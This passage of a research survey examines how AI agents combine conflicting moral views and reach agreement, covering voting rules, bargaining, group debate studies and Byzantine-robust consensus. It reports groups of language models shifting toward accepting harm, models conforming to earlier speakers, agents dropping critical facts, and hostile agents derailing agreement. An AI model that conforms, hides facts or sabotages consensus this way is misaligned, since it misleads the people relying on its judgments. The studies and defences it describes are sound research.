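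The parliament's decision depends on its voting rule. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting, in which a lottery picks the winner and each option's chance equals its share of the votes. Under plurality voting, a majority that agrees on an option can ignore everyone else. In a lottery, even a small party might win, so the others have a reason to offer it a compromise.

### One budget, four procedures

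Suppose the city has three options. Option A spends the whole million on the clinic, C spends it all on bus routes, and B pays for a smaller version of each. Three moral views score the options as follows.

| View | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health comes first | 0.40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone should have equal access to the city | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| The poorest come first | 0.25 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

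Three procedures turn these scores into a decision by calculation.

| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices of 100 delegates | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Expected score | 4.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| Expected score, with the health view's scores multiplied by ten | 40.0 | 27.85 | 6.0 |
| Weighted product | 0 | 6.24 | 0 |

A majority of delegates chooses C. Nobody votes for B, although every view gives it at least 6. The 60 delegates who favour C can pass it without help, so they have no reason to negotiate. The result also doesn't depend on how much is at stake, since C would still win if both views that favour it scored B at 9.9.

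The expected score of an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its view's weight. For B, this is 0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.25, just ahead of C. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this procedure in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The procedure selects the compromise that the majority missed, but it assumes that a point is worth the same on every view's scale. If the health view's scores are recorded as 100, 60 and 0, A wins, even though the view itself has not changed.

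Bargaining looks for an option that every view's delegates would rather have than no agreement. One common version, the Nash product, raises each score to the power of the view's weight and multiplies the results:

$$6^{0.40} \times 6^{0.35} \times 7^{0.25} \approx 6.24$$

This is the result for B. A and C get 0 because each scores 0 under at least one view. Multiplying the health view's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor, about 2.5, so B still wins.

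The calculation assumes that the city spends nothing if the delegates fail to agree, and that this outcome scores 0 on every view. A different fallback can change the result. If C goes ahead without an agreement, the delegates who favour C have no reason to accept B. Under proportional chances voting, the fallback is a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. This lottery scores an average of 4 points on the health view and 6 on each of the others. B scores 6, 6 and 7, so agreeing on B is better on two views and worse on none. The agreement has to be binding, because if all the other delegates vote for B, those for equal access can raise their own average from 6 to 7.4 by voting for C.

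The fourth procedure is to let people settle the disagreement. The agents give the city council the scores and the reasons for them, and perhaps point out that B is the only option with no score of 0 under any view. This takes time, and the city needs a rule for what happens meanwhile. If it keeps the money in the bank until the council decides, the delay hurts people who need a doctor or a bus.

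### Scores that have no common scale

There is no accepted way to convert points for health into points for equal access, so a critic can object that adding them is meaningless. Ecoffet and Lehman reply with the principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its weight and not on the size of the numbers it uses. They tried two ways of applying this principle to versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save people from a runaway trolley by harming someone else.

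In the first method, each theory had its own learning program with an equal budget of votes, and the system multiplied the votes by the theory's weight. The programs learned to cast all their votes for their favourite action. The theory with the larger weight therefore won, however many people were on the track, and the system never chose a compromise. With two trolley problems in a row, the programs saved some votes for the second if little was at stake in the first.

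The second method, variance voting, rescales the scores so that every theory's scores are equally spread out. It took account of the number of people on the track and sometimes chose a compromise. In the budget example, it picks B whichever scale the health view uses. However, adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone proposes D, which the health view scores at −20 and the other views at 0. D widens the spread of the health view's scores, so rescaling shrinks that view's gaps between A, B and C, and C now beats B. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same weakness when they added a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem. This violates independence, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

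Even if a common scale exists, a theory that assigns very large numbers can dominate the sum. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person. The left-hand room contains four people or, with equal probability, nobody. A utilitarian theory with a weight of 0.99 scores the left-hand room at −1 and the right-hand room at −2. A theory of absolute duties, with a weight of 0.01, scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left-hand room and −11.98 for the right-hand room, so the robot enters the right-hand room even though the theory with 99% of the weight ranks it lower.

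Szabo and colleagues propose ignoring the most extreme scores, up to a set share of the total weight, or using the weighted median score. With either method, the robot goes left. They acknowledge that with the median, a theory with more than half the weight always determines the outcome, no matter how much is at stake for the others. In the budget example, the median gives C, which the majority also chose.

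Using one fixed weight for each theory may also be too simple. Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that a method of combining theories should consider the context. For example, theories that judge actions by their consequences assume that an agent can predict those consequences.

Adjusting the weights for context can make an option lose even when every theory ranks it higher. Suppose one theory scores X at 9 and Y at 8, and another scores them at 3 and 2. If X's consequences are hard to predict, a program might give the first theory a weight of 0.2 when assessing X and 0.8 when assessing Y. X then gets 4.2 and Y gets 6.8, so Y wins. Szabo and Modgil accept such results and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. A critic could just as well take the reversal as a reason to keep the weights fixed.

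### Protecting minorities

The majority procedure gives nothing to the 40% who put health first, and if the city repeats it every year, they may never get anything. Bargaining can protect them, and there is some evidence that people find its results fairer. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine asked adults in the United States to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. For example, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, while the second has the larger product.

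When the two formulas disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54% of their answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product. These results show which compromises people prefer, so they are useful if the aim is a decision people will accept. All the groups were the same size, so the results don't show what people would think if the third group were very small.

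A group can also protect a minority by dividing the resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it intuitive that Jane should split her money between the two causes in proportion to her confidence in each theory, but they show that splitting can be disastrous in other cases. Suppose rising water threatens ten giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and there are only enough bricks to block one shaft. If the bricks are shared between the shafts, all the animals die, which is the worst result on any view that values them. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose that the theories' representatives bargain over the outcome instead of each controlling a share of the resources. The city faces a similar risk, because Option B works only if half a million pounds pays for a usable clinic.

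### Several agreements instead of one

Some decisions don't have to be the same for everyone. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a population settle on several agreements. Each agent has a value system, made up of weights for its values and a table of how well each option serves each value. Each agent also has a limit on how far it will move from its own position.

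Each agent repeatedly moves its position towards those of its neighbours, but is also pulled back towards its starting position, more strongly for values it cares about more. Two agents stay connected only while their positions are close enough to fall within both agents' limits, so the population can split into groups that each reach their own agreement.

Suppose two agents rate the safety of private cars at 7 and 3 on a seven-point scale. The first gives safety a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.6. If their limits allow an agreement, they settle on 3.8, much closer to the rating of the agent that cares more about safety. Agents therefore have a reason to exaggerate their weights. If the first agent also claimed a weight of 0.6, the agreement would move to 5, although it would have to claim less interest in other values.

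Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the estimated value systems of 876 people who took part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the widest limits, everyone was in one group. Narrower limits produced three groups, then eight, and finally 45, many of which had only one member. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy was for the municipality to become the country's sustainable energy provider, and another group ranked that policy last. In a second test, on survey data from 36 European countries, the number of groups ranged from one to 11.

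People were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single agreement that an earlier method produced. The comparison partly guarantees this result, because a person in a group of one can keep their own values unchanged. The researchers also set the limits from the distances between participants, without asking how far anyone would compromise, and let every simulated agent contact every other. The method could help a municipality that can adopt different policies in different districts, but one that has to choose a single policy for everyone would still need to reconcile the eight agreements.

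### Training models to negotiate

Another approach is to train language models to find compromises themselves. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 invented dilemmas. Two copies of the model took opposing positions, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and negotiated for up to seven rounds. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed and scored the final proposal from 0 to 5, with 0 for failing to agree. The training then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of dialogue that led to higher scores.

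During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's solutions to 100 new dilemmas with the original model's. It preferred the trained model's in 63% of the cases where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the two answers. It preferred them in 73% of such cases when the comparison was with a version trained for the same goal without negotiating.

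The scores rewarded "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The model therefore learned to reconcile two sets of values by using a third, which its developers had chosen. It also had an incentive to agree quickly, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. No people judged the results, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of negotiating from the effect of practising on dilemmas.

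One of the dilemmas shows how a compromise can avoid the hard part of a question. A therapist's client confesses to a crime that someone else is in prison for. One agent has to defend confidentiality and the other justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommended persuading the client to go to the authorities voluntarily, which would satisfy both. The advice is sensible, but the therapist still has to choose between the two values if the client refuses. Anantaprayoon and colleagues see such systems as aids to decision-making and want people to remain responsible for the final decision.

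### Who has the right to settle the question

Suppose the agents choose option B for the city. A resident who wanted the full clinic can ask who chose the weights, the options and the formula, and why the result should bind anyone. A fair calculation doesn't answer these questions, and neither does a compromise among the agents, since the residents never appointed them.

The city can reply if people with authority to decide approved the procedure beforehand. The council could debate and publish the weights, the formula and the fallback, let residents challenge them, and keep the power to overrule the result. Bao and colleagues accept that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, can't leave every disagreement open forever. They argue that the affected communities should then have authority over what developers measure, how developers combine conflicting views, and when a result becomes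 binding.

If nobody has given the agents that authority, Bao and colleagues want them to keep the conflicting positions separate and pass the case to people accountable for the decision. They also want the agents to apply some requirements before weighing any values. Suppose a hospital's compliance officer asks an AI system for a quick briefing on a suspected data leak. The system should first apply the privacy rules and the law, which no gain in speed can outweigh. It should then ask whether the officer is authorised and whether anyone has confirmed the leak. It should finish these steps before setting out the interests of the patients, the hospital board and the contractor under suspicion.

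Models may not notice that a question calls for this treatment. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between legitimate groups, or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses fully met their standard, and another 13.5% partly met it. The test was small and the researchers present it as a demonstration, but it is a reason not to rely on the agents alone to flag such cases. A program could instead calculate the result under several procedures and refer the decision to people whenever the results differ. It would refer the city's budget to the council, because majority voting gives C while the expected score and bargaining give B.

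## What groups of language models do with moral dilemmas

All the procedures for combining values start from scores that the agents have already given. Discussing the question first may change those scores. In experiments with moral dilemmas, discussion often changed agents' verdicts, and speaking order sometimes did too.

### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and three Qwen models. In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument about a dilemma and rated the decision in it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and rated the decision in every message. They were asked to reach a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted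 it. Each copy then gave a final argument and rating in private.

Groups of language models judged harmful acts more acceptable than single agents did in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a person directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. The difference was 0.594 on a logit scale. There was no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, such as flipping a switch that diverts a danger towards one person.

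A shift of 0.594 on this scale multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by $e^{0.594}$, or about 1.8. Suppose an agent working alone rates a decision at 5 or higher 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. In a group, the odds would be 1.8 to 4, so the agent would give such a rating about 31% of the time.

All six models shifted towards higher ratings in groups on these dilemmas. The estimated shift ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3. Across all models, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Single agents' average ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, one of the Qwen models. All of these are below the neutral rating of 4, so a group can shift upwards and still disapprove of the act.

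In one published discussion, two agents considered a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent chooses one to hand over. The first agent initially rated handing over one child at 2 and the second at 3. Each then praised the other's message, added a reason for leniency and often raised its rating, until both reached 6. In private afterwards, one agent stayed at 6 and the other went up to 7.

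With only two agents, neither faced a majority. They started one point apart, and small steps may have made it easier for them to move. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models arguments for positions at various distances from their own on a seven-point scale. Most of the models moved readily towards a position two points away, but hardly ever adopted one four or more points away. An agent that would reject a jump from 2 to 6 might therefore still reach 6 one point at a time.

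Keshmirian and colleagues compared single agents that answered once with group members that reconsidered their answers over several rounds, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from talking to others and how much from reconsidering. Bertalanič and Fortuna's control, in which agents revise alone, would have separated the two effects.

### What "utilitarian" means in these tests

Keshmirian and colleagues call the shift a "utilitarian boost". In their main test, an agent counts as more utilitarian if it gives a higher rating to an act that breaks a moral rule and produces a better overall outcome, whether or not it believes that well-being is all that matters. The agents in the wartime example raised their ratings largely because the enemy had forced the parent to choose, a reason many opponents of utilitarianism would accept.

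The researchers also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separates two attitudes that utilitarians combine. Impartial beneficence means giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, including strangers'. Instrumental harm means being willing to hurt someone as a means to a better outcome. An agent can score high on one and low on the other.

These dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a shift towards utilitarian ratings is not by itself a mistake. A utilitarian may think the single agents were too reluctant to save lives, while someone who believes in absolute duties will think the groups became worse. The shift still matters in practice, because a test of one agent may not predict what a group of its copies will do. A hospital that approved an advisory system after testing a single agent could get different advice once several agents start discussing each case.

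### Why the groups shifted

Human groups also accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do, according to research that Keshmirian and colleagues cite. There are at least three possible reasons: a group might care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or be less reluctant to act. In a standard dilemma, each would raise the rating, so the rating alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

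The CNI questionnaire separates them by varying the dilemmas. Acting produces the better outcome in some dilemmas and doing nothing does in others, and the better option sometimes breaks a moral rule and sometimes follows one. A group that cares more about consequences should favour the better outcome in all four combinations, while a group that is only keener to act should favour action even when it makes things worse. Using this method, Rokosz and colleagues found in 2025 that human groups had become more sensitive to consequences, with no change in their sensitivity to moral rules or their general preference for action or inaction.

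Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the model groups shifted for different reasons, becoming either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became more accepting of an act only when it broke a rule and produced the better outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 agents also became more accepting of some decisions with the worst outcomes, which greater concern for consequences can't explain.

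The evidence for these causes is much weaker than the evidence for the shift. When the researchers pooled all six models, the only significant change on the CNI questionnaire was in cases where acting was both better and permitted, a pattern they compare to the one in human groups. The evidence on impartiality is inconsistent. In the text, they report that impartial beneficence rose across the models as a whole, but the separate estimates are negative for five of the six, significantly so for three. Willingness to cause instrumental harm rose in five models, which fits better with weaker sensitivity to rules.

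The shift also depended on the set of dilemmas. In another test, which compared harmful actions with harmful failures to act, groups of Qwen2.5 agents accepted the actions less than single agents did, while groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 agents became less accepting of the failures to act. A designer therefore can't assume that discussion makes every moral verdict more utilitarian.

### When the order of speaking decides the verdict

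Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 more ordinary dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to choose one of five verdicts: the writer was at fault, the writer was not at fault, everyone was at fault, nobody was at fault, or more information was needed.

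In simultaneous debates, the usual procedure, two models answered separately in every round. In sequential debates, the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Both kinds of debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The table shows the results of the simultaneous debates.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Never agreed | How often each model changed its verdict |
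|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini settled 290 of their initial disagreements. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of the 290 ended with its original verdict. This made the pair more lenient, because in the first round GPT-4.1 had cleared the writer in 85% of cases and Gemini in 51%.

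In sequential debates, GPT-4.1 was much easier to sway than Claude. The two models agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. That 40% is lower than their rate of agreement when neither could see the other's answer.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to explain how GPT-4.1 could seem both stubborn and compliant. Its odds of giving a particular verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and 9.2 times as high if it had seen another agent give that verdict earlier in the same round. If GPT-4.1 were otherwise equally likely to choose either of two verdicts, one earlier speaker would raise its chance of agreeing with that speaker to about 90%. Earlier speakers in the same round had almost no effect on Claude's verdicts.

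Speaking order also mattered when all three models debated together. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer in more than 70% of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The researchers ran each debate only once, so some verdicts might have changed on a rerun even with the same order. They also describe the models as outdated, and newer ones may respond differently to speaking order.

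Newer models seem better at resisting a majority on moral questions. Wang and Koch had a model answer a dilemma and then read arguments from three copies of itself, each assigned to support or oppose its answer. Two small models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, steadily lost confidence as more copies opposed them. Five stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7-Max, kept their confidence when two of the three copies opposed them.

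The more capable models abandoned their answers in 41.5% of cases when all three copies opposed them, compared with 91.5% for the small models. But the more capable models differed widely. GPT-5.4 lost about as much confidence under unanimous opposition as the small models did, while GPT-5.4-mini became more confident.

### Agreement on values and loss of facts

Two models may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the similarity of two explanations as the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct values across both. If each explanation has five values and they share three, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

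Value similarity rose by 30% to 60% in simultaneous debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6% to 17% in those that never reached consensus. Models that came to agree also came to justify their verdicts in more similar terms. The values may have changed the verdict, or a model may have changed its verdict first and then adopted the other's reasons. Gemini's value labels are also imprecise. When one of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, the similarity to Gemini's labels was only 0.53.

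Shared values are also less reassuring if the agents have stopped mentioning important facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about 710 everyday moral conflicts and tracked which of those facts the agents repeated. They counted a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgment. After three rounds in which every agent read every other agent's messages, 47% of the critical facts still appeared in at least one GPT-4.1 agent's latest message, compared with 77% for Gemini 3 and 78% for Qwen 3.5.

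An agent may still take into account a fact that it doesn't repeat, so these figures don't show that the unrepeated facts had no influence. But a person who reads only the last round would miss those facts. If the writer of a post had apologised before the argument, for example, the record should keep that fact beside the verdict even if the agents have stopped discussing it.

### Whether the agents are competent to judge

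All these comparisons assume that an agent has a moral view that discussion can change. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that current agents may not have such a view. They propose four conditions that an agent's choices should meet, whatever its values are. In one of their three scenarios, an agent detects a chemical leak and an engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for legal review.

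Verdict stability means that rewording the scenario shouldn't change how often the agent intervenes. Monotonicity means that as the possible harm grows, the rate of intervention should stay the same or move in one direction. Decisiveness requires the agent to intervene nearly always or nearly never in a given situation. The last condition, Pareto viability, requires the agent to choose the option that everyone involved prefers, if there is one and those in charge allow it.

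Libert and colleagues tested nine models with five wordings of each scenario and five levels of severity, running each combination 100 times. No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. For eight of the nine, switching between two wordings at the same level of severity could change how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents can't yet follow any set of human values reliably, because a change of wording with no moral significance can reverse their decisions.

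Those gaps are each model's worst result, and there were only three scenarios. Four of the nine models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on the chemical leak, on a measure that combines all four conditions. Most models also responded consistently to greater severity. The decisiveness condition is itself open to dispute, because the lottery that Newberry and Ord favour for a moral parliament would fail it by design whenever the parliament is evenly divided.

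*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a more favourable account of models' abilities. Earlier research had scored models' free-form answers to moral dilemmas against philosophers' lists of the points a good analysis should cover, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write such lists themselves for the same dilemmas. The lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' free-form answers covered 68% to 72%.

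This result shows that models can identify most of the relevant considerations when asked directly, but not that they weigh them consistently. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, so producing a good list may be easy. An agent could list every important consideration in the chemical leak case and still reverse its decision when the question is reworded.

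A convincing answer to Libert and colleagues would require many more scenarios. The agents' verdicts should stay the same across new wordings and change when a morally important fact changes. Groups need their own test because one wording may sway every copy of a model in the same direction. A designer could give each agent a different wording and check whether the group's verdict becomes more stable, which none of these experiments tried.

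### Comparing solo, group and private answers

A designer can measure what discussion does to moral verdicts without deciding which verdicts are right. Suppose three agents rate the acceptability of the decisions in 100 dilemmas under five conditions, with these averages:

| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Alone, one answer | 3.0 |
| Alone, with the instructions for a debate | 3.1 |
| Alone, with those instructions and six rounds of revision | 3.3 |
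| In a group, last public answer | 4.2 |
| In a group, private final answer | 4.0 |

In this example, the instructions account for 0.1 points of the change, reconsidering for 0.2 and the other agents' messages for 0.9. When the agents answer privately, they move back by 0.2 points, which suggests that they made part of the public change to reach agreement. The other 0.7 points from the messages may reflect persuasion or drift. Private answers can't distinguish the two, because the agents have still read the whole discussion.

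The second condition matters because instructions alone can change a verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash cleared the writer in about 27% of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's cases when it worked alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read any other answer. A designer who compared only the solo and final answers would wrongly attribute this change to the discussion.

The average can also stay the same when ratings change in opposite directions, for example if discussion raises 50 ratings by two points and lowers the other 50 by two points. The designer should therefore also count the dilemmas in which the group crosses the neutral rating.

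To test the effect of speaking order, the designer can run each dilemma in all six possible orders of the three agents. The models' answers are partly random, so some verdicts would change even with a fixed order, and the designer needs to run one order six times for comparison. If the verdict varies on 12 of 100 dilemmas with a fixed order and on 30 when the order changes, the order probably affects about 18 dilemmas. If a verdict depends on speaking order, the record should give the result for each order, so that whoever makes the final decision can see that the agents didn't settle the question.

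## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty, hostile or have a stake

Most of the methods described so far assume that every agent takes part in good faith, even if it makes mistakes. But an agent may crash, send garbled messages, work for someone who wants the group to fail, or prefer a different outcome from the others. Computer scientists studied faulty and hostile participants long before language models existed, because a system with several processors has to keep working when one of them fails.

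### The Byzantine agreement problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. They must agree on a plan, such as whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors who tell different generals different things. A Byzantine agent, named after this problem, may behave arbitrarily, through fault or malice. An honest agent follows the procedure but can still be mistaken.

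The honest agents must all reach the same answer. They must also eventually decide, a requirement computer scientists call liveness, since a group could otherwise avoid every mistake by never deciding. Finally, the answer must be a permitted value. This requirement, called validity, stops the agents from agreeing simply by always answering 0, whatever was proposed. The designer chooses which values to permit. If the honest agents propose 10, 12 and 14, the designer might allow only those three numbers, or anything from 10 to 14.

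### How many Byzantine agents a group can tolerate

Lamport and colleagues show that a group needs at least 3B + 1 agents to tolerate B Byzantine ones. Four agents can tolerate one, and seven can tolerate two.

To see why three agents can't tolerate one faulty agent, suppose agent 3 sends its vote to agents 1 and 2. Agent 1 receives "accept", but agent 2 claims to have received "reject". Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 is lying or agent 3 sent two different votes. If agent 3 is honest, agent 1 has to record "accept", so it must do the same whenever it sees this pattern. By the same reasoning, agent 2 has to record "reject" if that is what it received. So when agent 3 is the liar, the two honest agents record different votes.

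Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three receivers tells the other two what the sender told it, then adopts the majority value among the three reports it holds. If the sender is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver has two true reports and one false one. If the sender lies, all three receivers are honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result (a default value if all three reports differ). The agents repeat this with each agent as the sender, so the honest agents end up with identical lists of votes. Any fixed voting rule then gives them the same decision.

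The bound also explains why many systems require about two-thirds of the votes. A group of seven that may contain two Byzantine agents can't wait for more than five votes, since two may never arrive. Any two sets of five agents out of seven share at least three members, and at least one of those is honest. If honest agents vote only once, the group can't approve two conflicting answers. With six agents, it could wait for at most four votes. Two sets of four may share just two members, and if both are Byzantine, the group could approve conflicting answers.

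The bound holds when every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and agents can tell when a message is missing. The basic procedure also requires every agent to be able to message every other one directly. If agents sign their messages and nobody can forge an honest agent's signature, the bound no longer applies, because two conflicting signed messages would expose agent 3. Honest agents can then agree on what each sender said, however many traitors there are. But signatures don't protect the vote itself, since a hostile majority can sign its votes and win.

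### Language models that don't finish

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking, without a program that computes the result for them. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it proposed a number with a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result was valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

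Even without a hostile agent, only 41.6% of 600 runs reached valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Most failures were timeouts. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention hostile agents and 59.1% when it warned that they might be present, though none were.

Both models are small and come from the same family, so stronger models may do much better. In tests by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo agents always reached full agreement by following the majority, although they had only two labels to choose from.

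Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single hostile agent made the success rate collapse, though the groups seldom settled on a forbidden number and mostly failed to finish. The stopping rule made it easier for hostile agents to cause this. If four hostile agents out of twelve never vote to stop, the group can finish only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round.

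These hostile agents were weaker than Lamport's traitors because they had to send the same message to everyone. A hostile agent could therefore probably do more damage to groups of these models than the experiment showed.

### Moving the rule outside the model

In every game without hostile agents, a program could have finished in one round. It would collect the starting numbers and give every agent the median, or the lower of the two middle numbers in an even-sized group. All the agents would then hold the same permitted number. The models instead had to work out which number the others would move to and whether to stop.

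A fixed rule can also limit what a hostile agent achieves. Suppose five agents propose 10, 12, 13, 14 and 50, and the agent proposing 50 is hostile. The plain mean is 19.8, which is higher than any honest proposal. A filter that drops the highest and lowest numbers leaves 12, 13 and 14, with a mean of 13. By choosing any number from 0 to 50, the hostile agent can move the plain mean between 9.8 and 19.8, but the filtered mean only between 11.7 and 13.

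The hostile agent might send 50 to some agents and 0 to others, so some calculate 13 and the rest 11.7. If two honest agents hold each value and all four repeat the procedure, the gap shrinks from 1.3 to at most about 0.4, and more rounds reduce it further. The designer can have the agents stop once the gap is too small to matter, or round to a whole number if their values are safely on the same side of a rounding boundary.

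*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested such a filter with 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2-3B. The program removed the most extreme proposals from both ends before each agent saw the list, but the model still chose its own next number. The hostile agents tried to pull the group towards both ends of the range. In one test, the filter always removed six numbers from each end, however many agents were hostile. The table shows how often the honest agents ended on the same number, with ten runs per cell.

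| Hostile agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when no agents were hostile, probably because it left each agent only a few similar numbers to choose from. A designer also needs only a reasonable upper limit on the number of hostile agents, not the exact number.

With 15 honest agents, the classical bound allows up to seven hostile ones. The filter kept working beyond that limit, but Anand and Pappas attribute this to their hostile agents proposing extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. A cleverer agent could avoid removal by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The game also ran for a fixed number of rounds, and any shared number counted as a success, so the results don't show whether the filter would have prevented the timeouts in Berdoz and colleagues'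 game.

### Filtering scores and written answers

Most answers from language models are text, which a program can't sort from lowest to highest. One solution is to have other agents score the answers and filter the scores. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe a system in which evaluators give each answer five marks out of 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' marks with the geometric median, the point z that minimises the total distance to all of them:

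$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert z - x_k \rVert$$

Here x_k is the list of five marks from evaluator k. If each evaluator gave only one mark, z would be the ordinary median. The further away an extreme mark is, the more it pulls on a mean, but its pull on the geometric median is the same at any distance.

In one example, Jo and Park had eight honest evaluators score ten answers, then added hostile evaluators that gave full marks to a hostile agent's answer and zero to the rest. The system still picked a correct answer with six hostile evaluators, but with seven it picked the hostile agent's answer.

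The geometric median's advantage was small in this case. Adding up the scores Jo and Park published shows that a plain mean would have resisted five hostile evaluators, and the ordinary median of each answer's total score would have resisted all seven. The honest evaluators also made mistakes, and their scores put a wrong answer in fourth place, above two correct ones.

Jo and Park report that their system answered 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which a group votes on one leader's answer. These scores are limited evidence that the system is more accurate, because Jo and Park simulated the other methods by assuming that the leader's answer ranked well below the best one. The system has a clearer advantage in speed, because it has no leader to attack. In the other methods, a hostile leader can force the group to start again with a new one.

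In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its own answer and the answers it receives, instead of trusting the confidence that other agents report. It discards up to F of the answers that scored lower than its own, starting with the worst, and then revises its answer using the rest. For example, if F is 2 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it discards the answers that scored 0.4 and 0.2 and uses the other two. Every agent needs more than F neighbours, or it might discard every answer it receives.

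Lee and colleagues tested this with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three hostile agents that always claimed full confidence. On competition mathematics problems, the honest agents' majority answer was right 93.3% of the time after six rounds, compared with 10% under an earlier method that relied on reported confidence.

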